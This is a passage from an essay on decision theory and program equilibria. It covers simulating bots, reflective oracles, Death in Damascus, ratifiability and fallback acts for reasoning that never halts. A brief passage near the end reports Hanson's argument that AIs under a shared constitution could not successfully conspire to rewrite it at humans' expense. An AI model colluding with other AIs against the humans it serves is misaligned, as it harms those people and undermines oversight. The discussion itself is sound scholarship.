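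Simulation can sometimes do better if the players use different designs. In a trust game from the same paper, player 1 has $3 and may send it to player 2, who receives double and can keep all $6 or return $4. If both programs choose their depth first and have separate lists, they can't sustain an exchange in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns the $4. But player 2 could submit a program that simply returns the $4, while player 1's program simulates it twice and sends the money only if both simulations return the $4. Player 2's program simulates nobody, so there is no branching. Player 1 needs the second simulation because, with only one, player 2 could use a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25 instead of $2. With two, any chance of keeping everything lowers player 2's average. Nobody yet knows exactly which equilibria such mixed designs can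 reach.

### Partners with a different design

Two players who both want to cooperate may use different methods. Oesterheld's note on compatibility shows that the grounded FairBot and the proof-based one, DUPOC, cooperate with each other. The argument treats DUPOC's search as unlimited and follows the one for two proof-based programs. The grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies DUPOC, so PA can prove from its code that it cooperates if DUPOC does. If PA proved that the grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC would find the proof and cooperate, and the grounded FairBot would then cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the grounded FairBot cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

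PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, so it defects against the grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld changes the test to require that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate whenever θ is at most 1 − ε, so a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 cooperates with a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01.

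With that adjustment, any pairing of these programs is an equilibrium with mutual cooperation, as long as ε is within the limit for the payoffs. The same is true of a variant that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Tennenholtz's program, which compares texts, isn't compatible with any of them. So players don't have to agree on a method in advance, but they do have to avoid text comparison, the most fragile method.

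### When a program still never answers

Grounded simulation doesn't guarantee an end if the other player submits a program that runs forever for some reason other than mutual simulation. The game can then assign a default outcome, as Oesterheld's note allows. Two plain copiers would then get 1 each if the default is defection and 2 each if it is cooperation.

If the grounded FairBot simulates a program that never halts, it never halts either, so by convention the game assigns the default act to both. FairBot would have copied that same act if the other program had performed the default. The same does not hold for a program that depends on more than one simulation, because a single endless simulation prevents it from using the results of the others.

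In practice, a referee has to use a time limit to apply the default. Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold whose rules disqualified any program that ran too long. A grounded FairBot with a very small ε can also exceed such a limit.

### Oracles that answer at random

In grounded simulation, each program draws its own random numbers. A more abstract approach puts the randomness into the forecasts. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question names a probability *p* and a program that returns 0 or 1, and asks whether the program returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the two are equal,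 it may answer at random. Each answer is independent of the others, even when a question is repeated.

The oracle avoids a contradiction because it may answer at random in a tie. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the program returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would always return 0. If it returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always return 1. The only possibility left is a probability of exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer yes or no with equal probability, which makes the program return 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

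An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts by asking which has the higher expected payoff. It never has to run the other agents' programs, so no chain of simulations begins. If every agent in a game chooses this way, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's act, or random mixture of acts, is a best response to the others. For example, in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, each agent plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

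However, which equilibrium the agents play depends on the oracle, and every Nash equilibrium of a game is played under some reflective oracle. For example, suppose two programs each cooperate if the oracle puts the other's probability of cooperating above 1/2. They both cooperate under one oracle, both defect under another, and each cooperate half the time under a third. By contrast, only one outcome is possible when the grounded FairBot meets its copy.

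Fallenstein and colleagues also extend the definition to programs that may run forever. The oracle must answer yes if the program returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, and no if it returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. A program that never returns anything meets neither condition, so the oracle may treat it as if it had returned either number, which amounts to an arbitrary default.

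Marion's first two clauses resemble the program that defies the oracle. Suppose she asks whether box B has a probability above 1/2 of being full. She takes both boxes if the answer is yes and only box B if it is no. The predictor asks whether she has a probability above 1/2 of taking only box B. It fills the box if the answer is yes and leaves it empty otherwise.

1. If box B were full more than half the time, Marion would always take both boxes. The predictor would then always leave it empty, which is a contradiction.
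2. If box B were full less than half the time, Marion would always take only box B, and the predictor would always fill it, which is another contradiction.
3. So box B is full exactly half the time.
4. Marion must also take only box B exactly half the time, since otherwise the predictor would always do the same thing.

Marion and the predictor act on separate answers from the oracle, so their acts are independent, and each of the four outcomes of Newcomb's problem has probability 1/4. Marion's average payoff is ($1,001,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,000 + $0)/4, or $500,500. The predictor is right only half the time, so it no longer fits the description of Newcomb's predictor.

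Grounded simulation gives Marion nearly the same result. Suppose she immediately takes only box B with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the predictor and follows her first two clauses. The predictor simulates her and fills box B if the simulated Marion takes only that box. If she takes only box B with probability *x*, the box is also full with probability *x*, so *x* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 1/(2 − ε).

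| Marion's rule | Takes only box B | Box B is full | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two clauses, with a reflective oracle | 50% | 50% | $500,500 |
| Grounded simulation, ε = 0.01 | 50.3% | 50.3% | about $503,000 |
| Grounded simulation, ε = 0.5 | 66.7% | 66.7% | $667,000 |
| Best response to any forecast | Never | Never | $1,000 |
| Take only box B at once | Always | Always | $1,000,000 |

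For two copiers, any ε above zero was enough for the better outcome, because each copy in the chain repeats the immediate act. Marion's clauses reverse the act at each step, so the chain ends in "take only box B" only about half the time. Her average payoff rises as ε increases, and it reaches the full million only when ε is 1 and she never simulates the predictor.

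## What do theories of deliberation say when no choice is stable?

Programs that simulate each other get stuck because a calculation never returns a result, but a person can also get stuck because each choice she leans towards gives her a reason to prefer another. The standard example is Death in Damascus, from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

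To make this a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper let the man know how Death works. Death filled in his appointment book weeks ago, using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the entry gives the city he will be in. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he has good evidence that the entry is for Aleppo, so he would do better to stay in Damascus. If he expects to stay, the same reasoning favors leaving. His best response to either forecast is to do the opposite, so there is no fixed point. He needs only an opinion about what he will do to get into this position, and doesn't have to simulate Death.

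The man is following causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it is likely to cause. His journey can't change the book, so he treats the entry as settled and asks which city is safer, given his current beliefs about the entry. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one was going to perform it. By that standard the two cities are equally bad news, so the man has no reason to keep changing his mind, though he still has to choose one.

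### Skyrms's model of deliberation

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In a model that the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed in 1990, an agent has credences about its own act as well as about the world, and deliberation changes both. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, describes the model as a cycle of two steps:

1. The agent works out the expected utility of each act, using its present credences about the world.
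2. It raises its credence in acts that look better than the status quo, and lowers its credence in acts that look worse.

The status quo is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to perform each one. This is the utility the agent would expect if chance settled its indecision, with those credences as the odds. Indecision therefore counts as a mixed act, one that leads to each option with some probability, and it is the default that a definite choice has to improve on.

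Skyrms describes rules of this kind as seeking the good. In Joyce's example, the agent multiplies its credence in each act by that act's expected utility, then divides the product by the status quo. Utilities are measured on a scale where the worst outcome is zero. Suppose life is worth 1 and death 0, Death's book is right 90 percent of the time about either choice, and the man starts with a credence of 0.8 that he will go to Aleppo.

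1. His credence that the entry is for Aleppo is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
2. Going to Aleppo is therefore worth 0.26, and staying in Damascus is worth 0.74.
3. The status quo is worth 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356.
4. His new credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.8 × 0.26/0.356, or about 0.58.

The next three rounds bring it to about 0.52, 0.503 and 0.501. At exactly 1/2, both cities and the status quo are worth 1/2, so he has no reason under the rule to change anything, and his deliberation is in equilibrium. If the book is never wrong, he reaches this equilibrium in one round.

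Some rules that seek the good never settle. Suppose the book is always right, and the man squares the expected utilities before using them to adjust his credences. His credence in Aleppo then starts at 0.8 and alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, because he moves towards the better-looking city each time but overshoots. Armendt notes that stepwise rules can oscillate, that continuous adjustment settles in this problem, and that damping the changes over time can guarantee that stepwise rules settle too. So whether the man deliberates forever depends partly on how sharply he adjusts his credences.

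The equilibrium shifts if one city is more attractive. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value survival at $1,000,000, make Death a perfect predictor, and add a $1,000 cost for fleeing. If *d* is the man's credence that he will stay, staying is worth $1,000,000(1 − *d*) and fleeing is worth $1,000,000*d* − $1,000. These are equal when *d* = 0.5005. The chance to save $1,000 makes him only 0.05 percentage points more likely to stay, because if *d* were any higher, fleeing would be worth more than staying in Damascus.

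Yudkowsky and Soares think it is obvious that the man should stay and save the $1,000, since he will die wherever he goes. Under their functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. Death has predicted the output of the man's procedure, so a different output would have meant a different forecast. An agent using the same method takes only box B in Newcomb's problem.

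They also offer the causal reasoner, for $1, a coin so random that even Death can't predict it. At equilibrium, he calculates that each city is worth $499,500. Choosing by a fair coin is also worth $499,500, which is half of $1,000,000 less half of the $1,000 fare, so he won't pay $1 for it. Yet he knows that Death will certainly find him without the coin and that he would have an even chance of living with it, so it is hard to defend a theory on which he should refuse.

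### What should the agent do at equilibrium?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways such a man might stop. He could ride to Aleppo while still believing he has chosen Damascus. He could keep revising his credences until Death arrives, which in effect means staying in Damascus. He could give up after a set number of rounds and go wherever looks better at that moment, which is a time limit without an act chosen beforehand. Or he could settle into the balanced credences, using a source of randomness that Death can predict but he can't.

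Several philosophers start from the balanced credences but disagree about what it means to act on them. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He discusses Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he would put the chance at 90 percent if he knew he was going to press, and pressing would then be worth −89. If he knew he wasn't going to press, he would be sure that he wasn't a psychopath, and pressing would be worth 10. He reaches equilibrium when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is about 10 percent. (The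 figures Arntzenius gives are slightly lower and don't quite balance.)

For Arntzenius, to make a mixed decision is just to have such credences at the end of rational deliberation. His theory therefore applies to Johnny's beliefs about his act and not to the act itself, which Arntzenius admits is "odd, to say the least". It doesn't determine whether Johnny should press the button. Arntzenius is reluctant to treat a mixed decision as a decision to act with certain probabilities, because people rarely have a chance device to carry it out. If Johnny had one, he would face a different problem, with a separate act for every setting of the device.

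Harper does treat the solution as a mixed act. Neither going to Aleppo nor staying is ratifiable, because once the man is certain he will do one, the other looks better. Tossing a coin is ratifiable, because if he is certain he will toss it, neither city looks better than the toss. Armendt thinks this may be a good idea, but mentions Paul Weirich's reply that Death might know when someone has used a coin and come for him wherever he is. Armendt also warns against solving a problem by giving the agent options it didn't have.

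Joyce thinks the agent should reason its way to equilibrium and then do whatever it likes. He compares an agent that acts on its first assessment to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card. She can estimate her chances without looking, but she would be foolish to act on that estimate when she could just look. An agent's assessment of its options is also freely available evidence about what it will do, and in these problems what it will do is evidence about the world.

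Joyce applies this to Murder Lesion, which Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory. In Joyce's version, an assassin is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them more nerve but makes their hands tremble. Of those with the lesion, eight in ten can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, only one in ten can, and they always hit.

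The assassin starts with a credence of 20 percent that she has the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, while not shooting is worth 0. Egan concluded that causal decision theory recommends shooting, which he thought was irrational. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the more she leans towards shooting, the more she should expect to miss. If she leans towards not shooting, she becomes more confident that she would hit. She reaches equilibrium when her credence that she has the lesion is 25 percent, because shooting is then also worth 0.

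At that point, Joyce says, she may shoot, refrain, or toss a coin with any bias. He calls this picking, which means selecting among equally good acts by a process that reflects no reason to prefer one of them. Picking keeps an agent from getting stuck like Buridan's ass, which could never choose between two equally attractive haystacks. It is unusual as a fallback because it designates no particular act. It is justified because the inner procedure has found the acts equally good.

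The assassin knows that she will regret whatever she picks, but Joyce replies that she doesn't know whether the regret will be warranted. At equilibrium, she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that shooting would be a mistake and a 75 percent chance that refraining would be. The two risks balance because missing would be three times as bad as hitting would be good. Joyce gives the same answer even if the correlation is so strong that deciding to shoot would make her practically certain that she would miss, which is the hardest part of his view to accept. He argues that people who balk at shooting may prefer the status quo to a risk, as people do in many psychological experiments.

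### When may deliberation stop?

Arntzenius goes further than Joyce and says that an ideally rational person must always be in equilibrium, so the step-by-step model is only an aid to finding equilibrium. Armendt thinks neither requirement is part of causal decision theory. As he reads the theory, the right act at every moment of deliberation is the one that looks best on the agent's current beliefs. Deliberation may end at equilibrium, or because the agent gets tired or has other things to do. On this view, the assassin should shoot if she has to act on her first assessment, and refrain if she has to act just after concluding that she would probably miss.

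This makes her act depend on when the interruption comes, which looks arbitrary. Armendt would say that her act depends on her beliefs, as it should, and that they happen to be changing. He also says Joyce would agree that an agent may stop early if thinking takes time or effort. Their disagreement therefore matters most when deliberation takes neither, which is rare in real decisions.

Armendt also gives practical advice for problems without neat symmetry, where the equilibrium can be very hard to calculate. If an agent sees after a couple of steps that its reasoning will end in a tie, it can skip the remaining steps and "just pick". The detector for this fallback rule is the agent's recognition of a familiar pattern, which Armendt admits can miss cases or be triggered by mistake. With more than two options, the agent may also have to exclude some that would not be tied at equilibrium.

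### What if someone can predict how the indecision ends?

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and those instructions should cover cases where no act is ratifiable. Balanced credences don't determine which city the man goes to. Something still has to turn his indecision into behaviour, and Death may be able to predict what he does.

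If death is worth −10 and survival 0, balanced indecision is worth −5 in Skyrms's model, the same as going to either city. But if Death can foresee where the indecision will lead, the man is certain to die, so indecision is worth −10. He still doesn't know where Death is waiting, so each city, considered separately, gives him an even chance of survival and is worth −5. Going to either city now looks better than staying undecided, but as soon as he settles on one, the other looks better, so neither the choices nor the indecision is stable.

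Schwarz changes the example so that Death predicts definite decisions correctly 60 percent of the time and the results of indecision every time. The man then has a 40 percent chance of survival if he decides on a city, and none if he remains undecided. It seems that he should choose one of the cities, and that it doesn't matter which. Schwarz raises a similar difficulty for Arntzenius's approach, which concerns only what the agent believes, by imagining that Death has a sister who kills anyone who ends up unsure what he will do.

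A commenter on the post objected that a theory that treats indecision as a third option would both require and forbid it. The only equilibrium would give a credence of 1/2 to each city and zero to indecision, but having those credences is what it means to be undecided. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't a further option, but replied that a theory that recommends it still has to account for its drawbacks. This seems right, because the man's prospects depend on what happens to undecided people, whatever we call their state.

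Schwarz isn't sure what to conclude. Perhaps every choice is irrational in such a case, or decision theory gives no answer, or what the man may do is indeterminate. The remaining possibility is that a backup rule selects among the unstable choices.

### Ratifiable acts first, then another standard

In the early 1980s, according to *Back to ratificationism?*, a popular response to unstable problems was to add a ratifiability condition to causal decision theory. Formally, an act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B, the expected utility of A given a decision to do A is at least as high as the expected utility of B given that same decision. If only ratifiable acts can be rational, then the man in Damascus can't rationally go to either city. A two-stage rule gives him something to do:

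1. If any acts are ratifiable, choose among them.
2. If none are, choose by another standard.

Egan considered a version he called lexical ratificationism, which uses the evidential standard at the second stage. "Lexical" means that the first stage has absolute priority, as the first letter does in alphabetical order.

We can test this rule on Murder Lesion, using the assassin's initial credences. If she decides to shoot, her credence that she has the lesion rises to 2/3, so shooting is worth about −16.7 and refraining is worth 0. If she decides to refrain, that credence drops to about 5 percent, so shooting would be worth about 7.9. Neither act is ratifiable, so the rule's second stage applies. Learning that she will shoot is worth −16.7 and learning that she will refrain is worth 0, so the rule recommends refraining, which is what Egan thought a rational person would do. The rule also recommends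 staying in the version of Death in Damascus where fleeing costs $1,000.

The first stage matters too, because the evidential standard has well-known problems. In the chewing-gum case, chewing soothes the throat but is a sign of the hidden condition that causes lesions, so the evidential standard favors not chewing if the bad news outweighs the benefit. But chewing is better whether or not a person has the condition, so it is the only ratifiable act, and the two-stage rule selects it.

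Giving ratifiability absolute priority causes trouble when the only ratifiable act is terrible. In Schwarz's example, the god Dionysos predicts which of three cities a traveller will visit. If he predicts Aleppo or Damascus, he waits in that city to subject the traveller to a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicts Homs, he releases a deadly gas in Aleppo and Damascus. In Homs, someone else will torture the traveller whatever Dionysos predicts.

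| | Forecast: Aleppo | Forecast: Damascus | Forecast: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stays in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Goes to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

If the traveller decides on Aleppo, Damascus looks slightly better, and vice versa. If he decides on Homs, he should expect gas in the other two cities, so Homs still looks best. Homs is therefore ratifiable, and the two-stage rule sends him there, where he gets −20. He could have had about −1 in either of the other cities, but the rule never reaches its second stage, which would have chosen one of them.

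Egan rejected lexical ratificationism because of a similar example by Anil Gupta, which Joyce retells. People inclined to smoke cigars would do slightly better with cigarettes, and people inclined to smoke cigarettes would do slightly better with cigars. Both groups would do much worse by not smoking. People inclined not to smoke would do slightly worse by smoking. Only abstaining is ratifiable, so lexical ratificationism recommends it even to a person who is nearly certain that she will smoke and so expects abstaining to be horrible for her. Joyce's own view does not recommend abstaining to her, because it gives ratifiability no special weight and her expected utility for abstaining is very low.

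Schwarz allows that a traveller might defend going to Homs. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem say they wish the predictor had expected something else, but they can't change the contents now. The traveller can likewise say that Dionysos has already prepared the gas. This defence is consistent, but it requires him to accept torture because of a threat that exists only if people like him choose Homs.

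Schwarz tentatively suggests assessing groups of acts as well as single acts. The group "Aleppo or Damascus" is ratifiable because, if the traveller is going to one of those cities, each is worth about −0.5 on average and Homs is worth −10. The agent finds all the ratifiable groups, counting a single act as a group of one, keeps the best of them and discards all other acts. If some state of indecision among the remaining acts is stable, that state is the answer. Otherwise, any remaining act is permissible. In the traveller's case, Dionysos can foresee the results of indecision, so no such state is stable and either Aleppo or Damascus is permissible.

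The commenter proposed a rule with no second stage, which is to choose the act that would give the best news about how much better it makes things than the alternatives would. If the traveller goes to Homs, he will think he has made things 5 better than they would have been elsewhere. If he goes to Aleppo or Damascus, he will think he has made them 9 better than they would have been in Homs. By this rule, he should therefore avoid Homs. But if we change each −25 to −30, the advantage of Homs becomes 10, and he should go there. In *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood also seeks a single theory that accommodates Egan's cases while departing as little as possible from causal decision theory.

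| Rule | Murder Lesion | Dionysos |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifiable acts first, then the evidential standard | Refrain | Homs |
| Ratifiable acts first, then pick | Either act | Homs |
| Evidential standard alone | Refrain | Aleppo or Damascus |
| Ratifiable groups of acts first | Stay undecided if that is stable, otherwise either act | Aleppo or Damascus |
| Best news about the difference the act makes | Refrain | Aleppo or Damascus |

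The first two rows show that changing the fallback changes the answer to Murder Lesion but makes no difference to the traveller. His trouble comes from the test that decides whether the fallback applies.

### How close is this to reasoning that never halts?

An agent with finitely many options can always find out whether any of them is ratifiable, as long as it knows what it would believe after deciding on each. With three options, it makes three checks, each comparing one act with the other two. Because these checks always finish and give the correct answer, an agent following a two-stage ratifiability rule can always determine whether it needs the fallback, which no rule can do for arbitrary programs.

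Finding the equilibrium also differs from waiting for a program to finish, because the man in Damascus has a usable credence after each round. He may need infinitely many rounds to bring it to exactly 1/2, but he can find that end point by solving one equation. Two programs that simulate each other have no provisional answer at any stage.

The resemblance is closer when an agent reacts to a forecast of its own act. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes Bob, who learns what probability a machine gives to his doing something. He does it if the probability is below 50 percent and doesn't otherwise. The post compares this to the halting problem. Like an agent that runs its predictor in order to defy it, Bob has a definite response to every forecast, including 50 percent, so no forecast of his act is accurate. The man in Damascus is indifferent at 1/2, so he has no definite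 response there, and a credence of 1/2 can be stable for him, much as a reflective oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random in a tie. Schwarz's version of Death removes this way out by predicting how the tie will break.

A ratifiability rule and Marion's rule also disagree about Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice, because it is the best response to either forecast. Lexical ratificationism therefore selects both boxes at its first stage, which yields $1,000 if the predictor is accurate, although the evidential standard at its second stage would have selected only box B. Marion gets the million because no choice is stable under her first two clauses, so she has to fall back.

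## What could justify one designated act over another?

Marion falls back on box B because somebody wrote box B into her rule. In the comment on Slimepriestess's post that raised the halting problem, Anon User also complained that the rule assumes "some way to find the best fallback decision", and so comes close to assuming a solution to the original problem. The only reply addressed the point about halting but not this complaint.

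We can sharpen the complaint into a dilemma. If Marion has a good way to tell which act to designate, she could use it from the start and never enter the loop. If she doesn't, she is guessing when she designates box B, and the million she wins doesn't count in favor of her rule.

### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

Marion could choose a number, *n*, instead of an act. She would go round her circle for *n* steps and then do whatever she then favours. Suppose she starts from the forecast that she will take both boxes, and counts each response to a forecast as one step. That forecast leaves box B empty, so after one step she favours taking only box B. The predictor would respond by filling it, so after two steps she favours taking both boxes. She therefore takes only box B if *n* is odd and both boxes if *n* is even.

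A predictor who knows *n* can do the same count. Marion therefore gets $1,000,000 with a limit of 999,999 steps and $1,000 with a limit of a million. If she starts from the opposite forecast, the two results swap. Nothing about the boxes favours odd numbers, so by choosing *n* and a starting point she has chosen a designated act without giving a reason for it.

In *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures*, Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2013) describe an office building with the same problem. Brian leaves his office after dark, switches off the light and forgets his phone. The camera can't see in the dark, so the building's control system relies on the phone, concludes that Brian is there and switches the light on. The camera then shows an empty room, so the system switches the light off and has to rely on the phone again. The light is on at odd instants and off at even ones. This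 case has a right answer, because Brian has gone home, and a system that stops at an odd instant gets it wrong.

Running out of patience is no better a justification. Baroni and colleagues discuss quarrels in which two parties repeat themselves until one gives in from fatigue, and suggest that we may regard such an outcome as "non-rational".

With three parties, the result depends on the remainder when we divide *n* by three. A commenter on *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's 2009 post about problems he couldn't solve, imagines players A, B and C dividing a pie by majority vote:

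| Proposal | A gets | B gets | C gets | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's | 0% | 55% | 45% | B and C |
| A's | 50% | 0% | 50% | A and C |
| B's | 55% | 45% | 0% | A and B |

After B's proposal, C can return to the first one, and a majority will again prefer it, so whoever stops the bargaining decides who gets nothing. The commenter suggests an equal split, arguing that each player can expect about a third from continuing the cycle and so has no reason to reopen the deal. With these figures the averages are 35, 33 and 32 percent, so the argument holds only roughly. Still, it derives the designated act from the loop itself, which a step limit doesn't do. Marion can't use this method because she can't take one and a half boxes.

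### Why a designated act can be easier to judge

In Newcomb's problem, judging a designated act is much easier than solving the original problem, contrary to the dilemma's assumption that it is just as hard. Marion's inner procedure has to respond to a forecast that depends on her response. But her designated act is fixed, so the predictor can foresee it, and anyone can compare the two candidates without going through her reasoning. Falling back on box B is worth $1,000,000, and falling back on both boxes is worth $1,000.

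A designated act can be justified as the one that the best policy, chosen in advance, would prescribe. *Timeless Decision Theory* gives an example where the advance view matters. An honest predictor tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed heads, the predictor would ask her for $1,000. If it landed tails, the predictor would give her $1,000,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on heads. The coin landed heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $499,500 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000), and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. Yudkowsky thinks she should pay, but admits that he has no general theory that gives this answer.

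The objector may ask why Marion uses an inner procedure at all if she can compare policies. The inner procedure can do better when there is no loop, as it does against a careless predictor. She only has to compare policies for the cases where the inner procedure fails.

But she must then know how others will respond to her rule, including whether they can foresee it, and how the designated act interacts with the inner procedure. For instance, cooperation is the right immediate act for a program that uses grounded simulation, while a program that searches for a proof of cooperation can safely designate defection.

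### What can an agent do if it knows less?

An agent that cannot predict how others will respond to its policy could choose the act whose worst possible result is least bad. This requires a list of possible results but no probabilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this rule selects defection, which guarantees at least 1, and in the Simplified Adversarial Offer it selects the sure payment of 1/2. In Newcomb's problem it selects both boxes, because box B might be empty. A predictor who foresees this leaves box B empty, so Marion gets only $1,000. But if she counts only the results that a correct prediction allows, the worst result of taking only box B is $1,000,000, and the rule selects that instead. The rule's choice therefore depends on which results she considers possible, and she has to judge that after her reasoning about the predictor has failed.

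Choosing at random requires even less knowledge, because Marion needs only a list of her options. It does no harm if the options are equally good, but otherwise it mixes good results with bad ones. If she tosses a fair coin and the predictor can do no better than chance at guessing how it lands, she averages $500,500.

To justify doing nothing as the fallback, a decision-maker has to know what will happen in the meantime, even though it seems the most modest option. Baroni and colleagues recall Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. Near the pool the robot perceives a danger and retreats. Further away the danger seems smaller, so it obeys its orders and heads back towards the pool. The men get no selenium, just as if the robot had decided against the errand.

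Sometimes people want nothing to change. Robin Hanson, who gave Yudkowsky a ten-player version of the pie problem, used the problem to argue that AIs living with humans under a shared constitution could not conspire to rewrite that constitution at the humans' expense. Another coalition could always offer some of the conspirators a better deal, so the constitution would stay as it was. Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't intend to rely on this. Even if the argument works, the same instability among coalitions would protect any arrangement already in force, good or bad.

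### Two friends and two meeting places

A policy is harder to judge when the other party is choosing a fallback too. Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet but can't communicate. Ana prefers the museum and Ben the harbour. Each would rather meet at the other's favourite place than be alone at their own. Ana's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben goes to the museum | Ben goes to the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to the museum | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
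| Ana goes to the harbour | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Ana and Ben each try to predict where the other will go and to go there too, so each simulates the other and neither simulation ends. Suppose both then use the rule that worked for Marion in Newcomb's problem and settle for the next-best outcome. Ana gives up on the museum and goes to the harbour, while Ben gives up on the harbour and goes to the museum. Each ends up alone in the place they like less, with a payoff of 0.

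Ana and Ben miss each other again if Slimepriestess's rule selects the best outcome that doesn't lead to endless reasoning, as a defender might argue. On that reading, Ana's first choice qualifies because meeting at the museum could happen if Ben forecast her correctly. Ben's first choice qualifies too, so she goes to the museum, he goes to the harbour, and each gets 1.

Any rule that depends only on the friends' preferences and leaves nothing to chance has the same problem. Because their preferences mirror each other, such a rule sends each friend to their own favourite place or each to the other's. To meet reliably, they need something that breaks the symmetry.

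A focal point can justify one designated act over another. If both friends remember that they met at the museum last time, and each expects the other to remember it, both can go there, for payoffs of 3 and 2. That shared memory is reason enough to choose the museum, even if it has no other merit. The objection that the choice is arbitrary is much weaker here, because an arbitrary place that both friends choose is better than a well-argued one that only one of them chooses.

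A focal point requires knowledge of what others find obvious, and people who have the same obvious idea may still express it differently. In an example Oesterheld gives Filan, one programmer writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another tells the program to defect if the two differ and otherwise cooperate. Both have thought of Tennenholtz's solution, but their programs defect against each other because the code is different.

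The friends could also agree on a general method for choosing among equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published one in 1988, based on stability and focal points. *General Social Agents* (2025) applies a slightly modified version to 1,500 games, one of which has 10,051 equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy. The method produced a single prediction for 1,487 of the games. But the paper notes that no criterion for choosing the best such equilibrium has universal support, so Ana would have to guess whether Ben uses this one.

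If there is no landmark and no agreed method, choosing at random helps a little. If both friends toss a fair coin, each averages 1.5. If each instead goes to their own favourite place with probability 5/8, the average rises to about 1.56, which is the best that two friends following the same rule can do without a shared signal.

| Designated act | What the agent must know | Newcomb's problem | Meeting game, if both use it |
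|---|---|---|---|
| Next-best outcome | Its ranking of outcomes, and which can occur | $1,000,000 | 0 or 1 each, depending on the reading |
| Best worst case | Which results are possible | $1,000, if the forecast might be wrong | 1 each |
| Focal point | What others find obvious | No answer, because the predictor matches either act | 3 and 2, if both think of the museum |
| Random act | Its options | $500,500, if the predictor also tosses a coin | 1.5 each |
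| Doing nothing | What happens in the meantime | $0 | 0 each, if staying at home is worth 0 |
| Best policy in advance | How others respond to its rule | $1,000,000 | 1.56 each, without a shared signal |

In some loops, the parties do well only if their fallbacks differ. Baroni and colleagues describe three traders, each of whom has offered a swap to one neighbour and received a more attractive offer from the other. A trader must withdraw its own offer before it may accept the better one. All three withdraw at once, find that the better offer has gone too, and start again. If all three stand by their offers, nobody is free to accept anything. But if exactly one stands by its offer while the others stay free to accept, the trader who received that offer can take it, and one more swap then gives all three the goods they like most. Any of the three could be the one that stands by its offer,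 so somebody has to choose one arbitrarily.

### A rule for choosing rules

Anon User's complaint leads to a regress. Marion needs a rule to choose a designated act. She could have used other rules, so she seems to need a second rule for choosing the first, and so on. Economists face this regress when they try to account for the time and effort that thinking takes. The statistician Leonard Savage noted in 1967 that expected utility theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. If she should sometimes stop before finishing, she has to decide how much to compute, and that decision also takes thought.

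Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress can come to an end. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or an unknown amount, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. She knows how the amount depends on the number, but not what it is. A description of her choice builds up in rounds:

1. At first, her options are the two acts.
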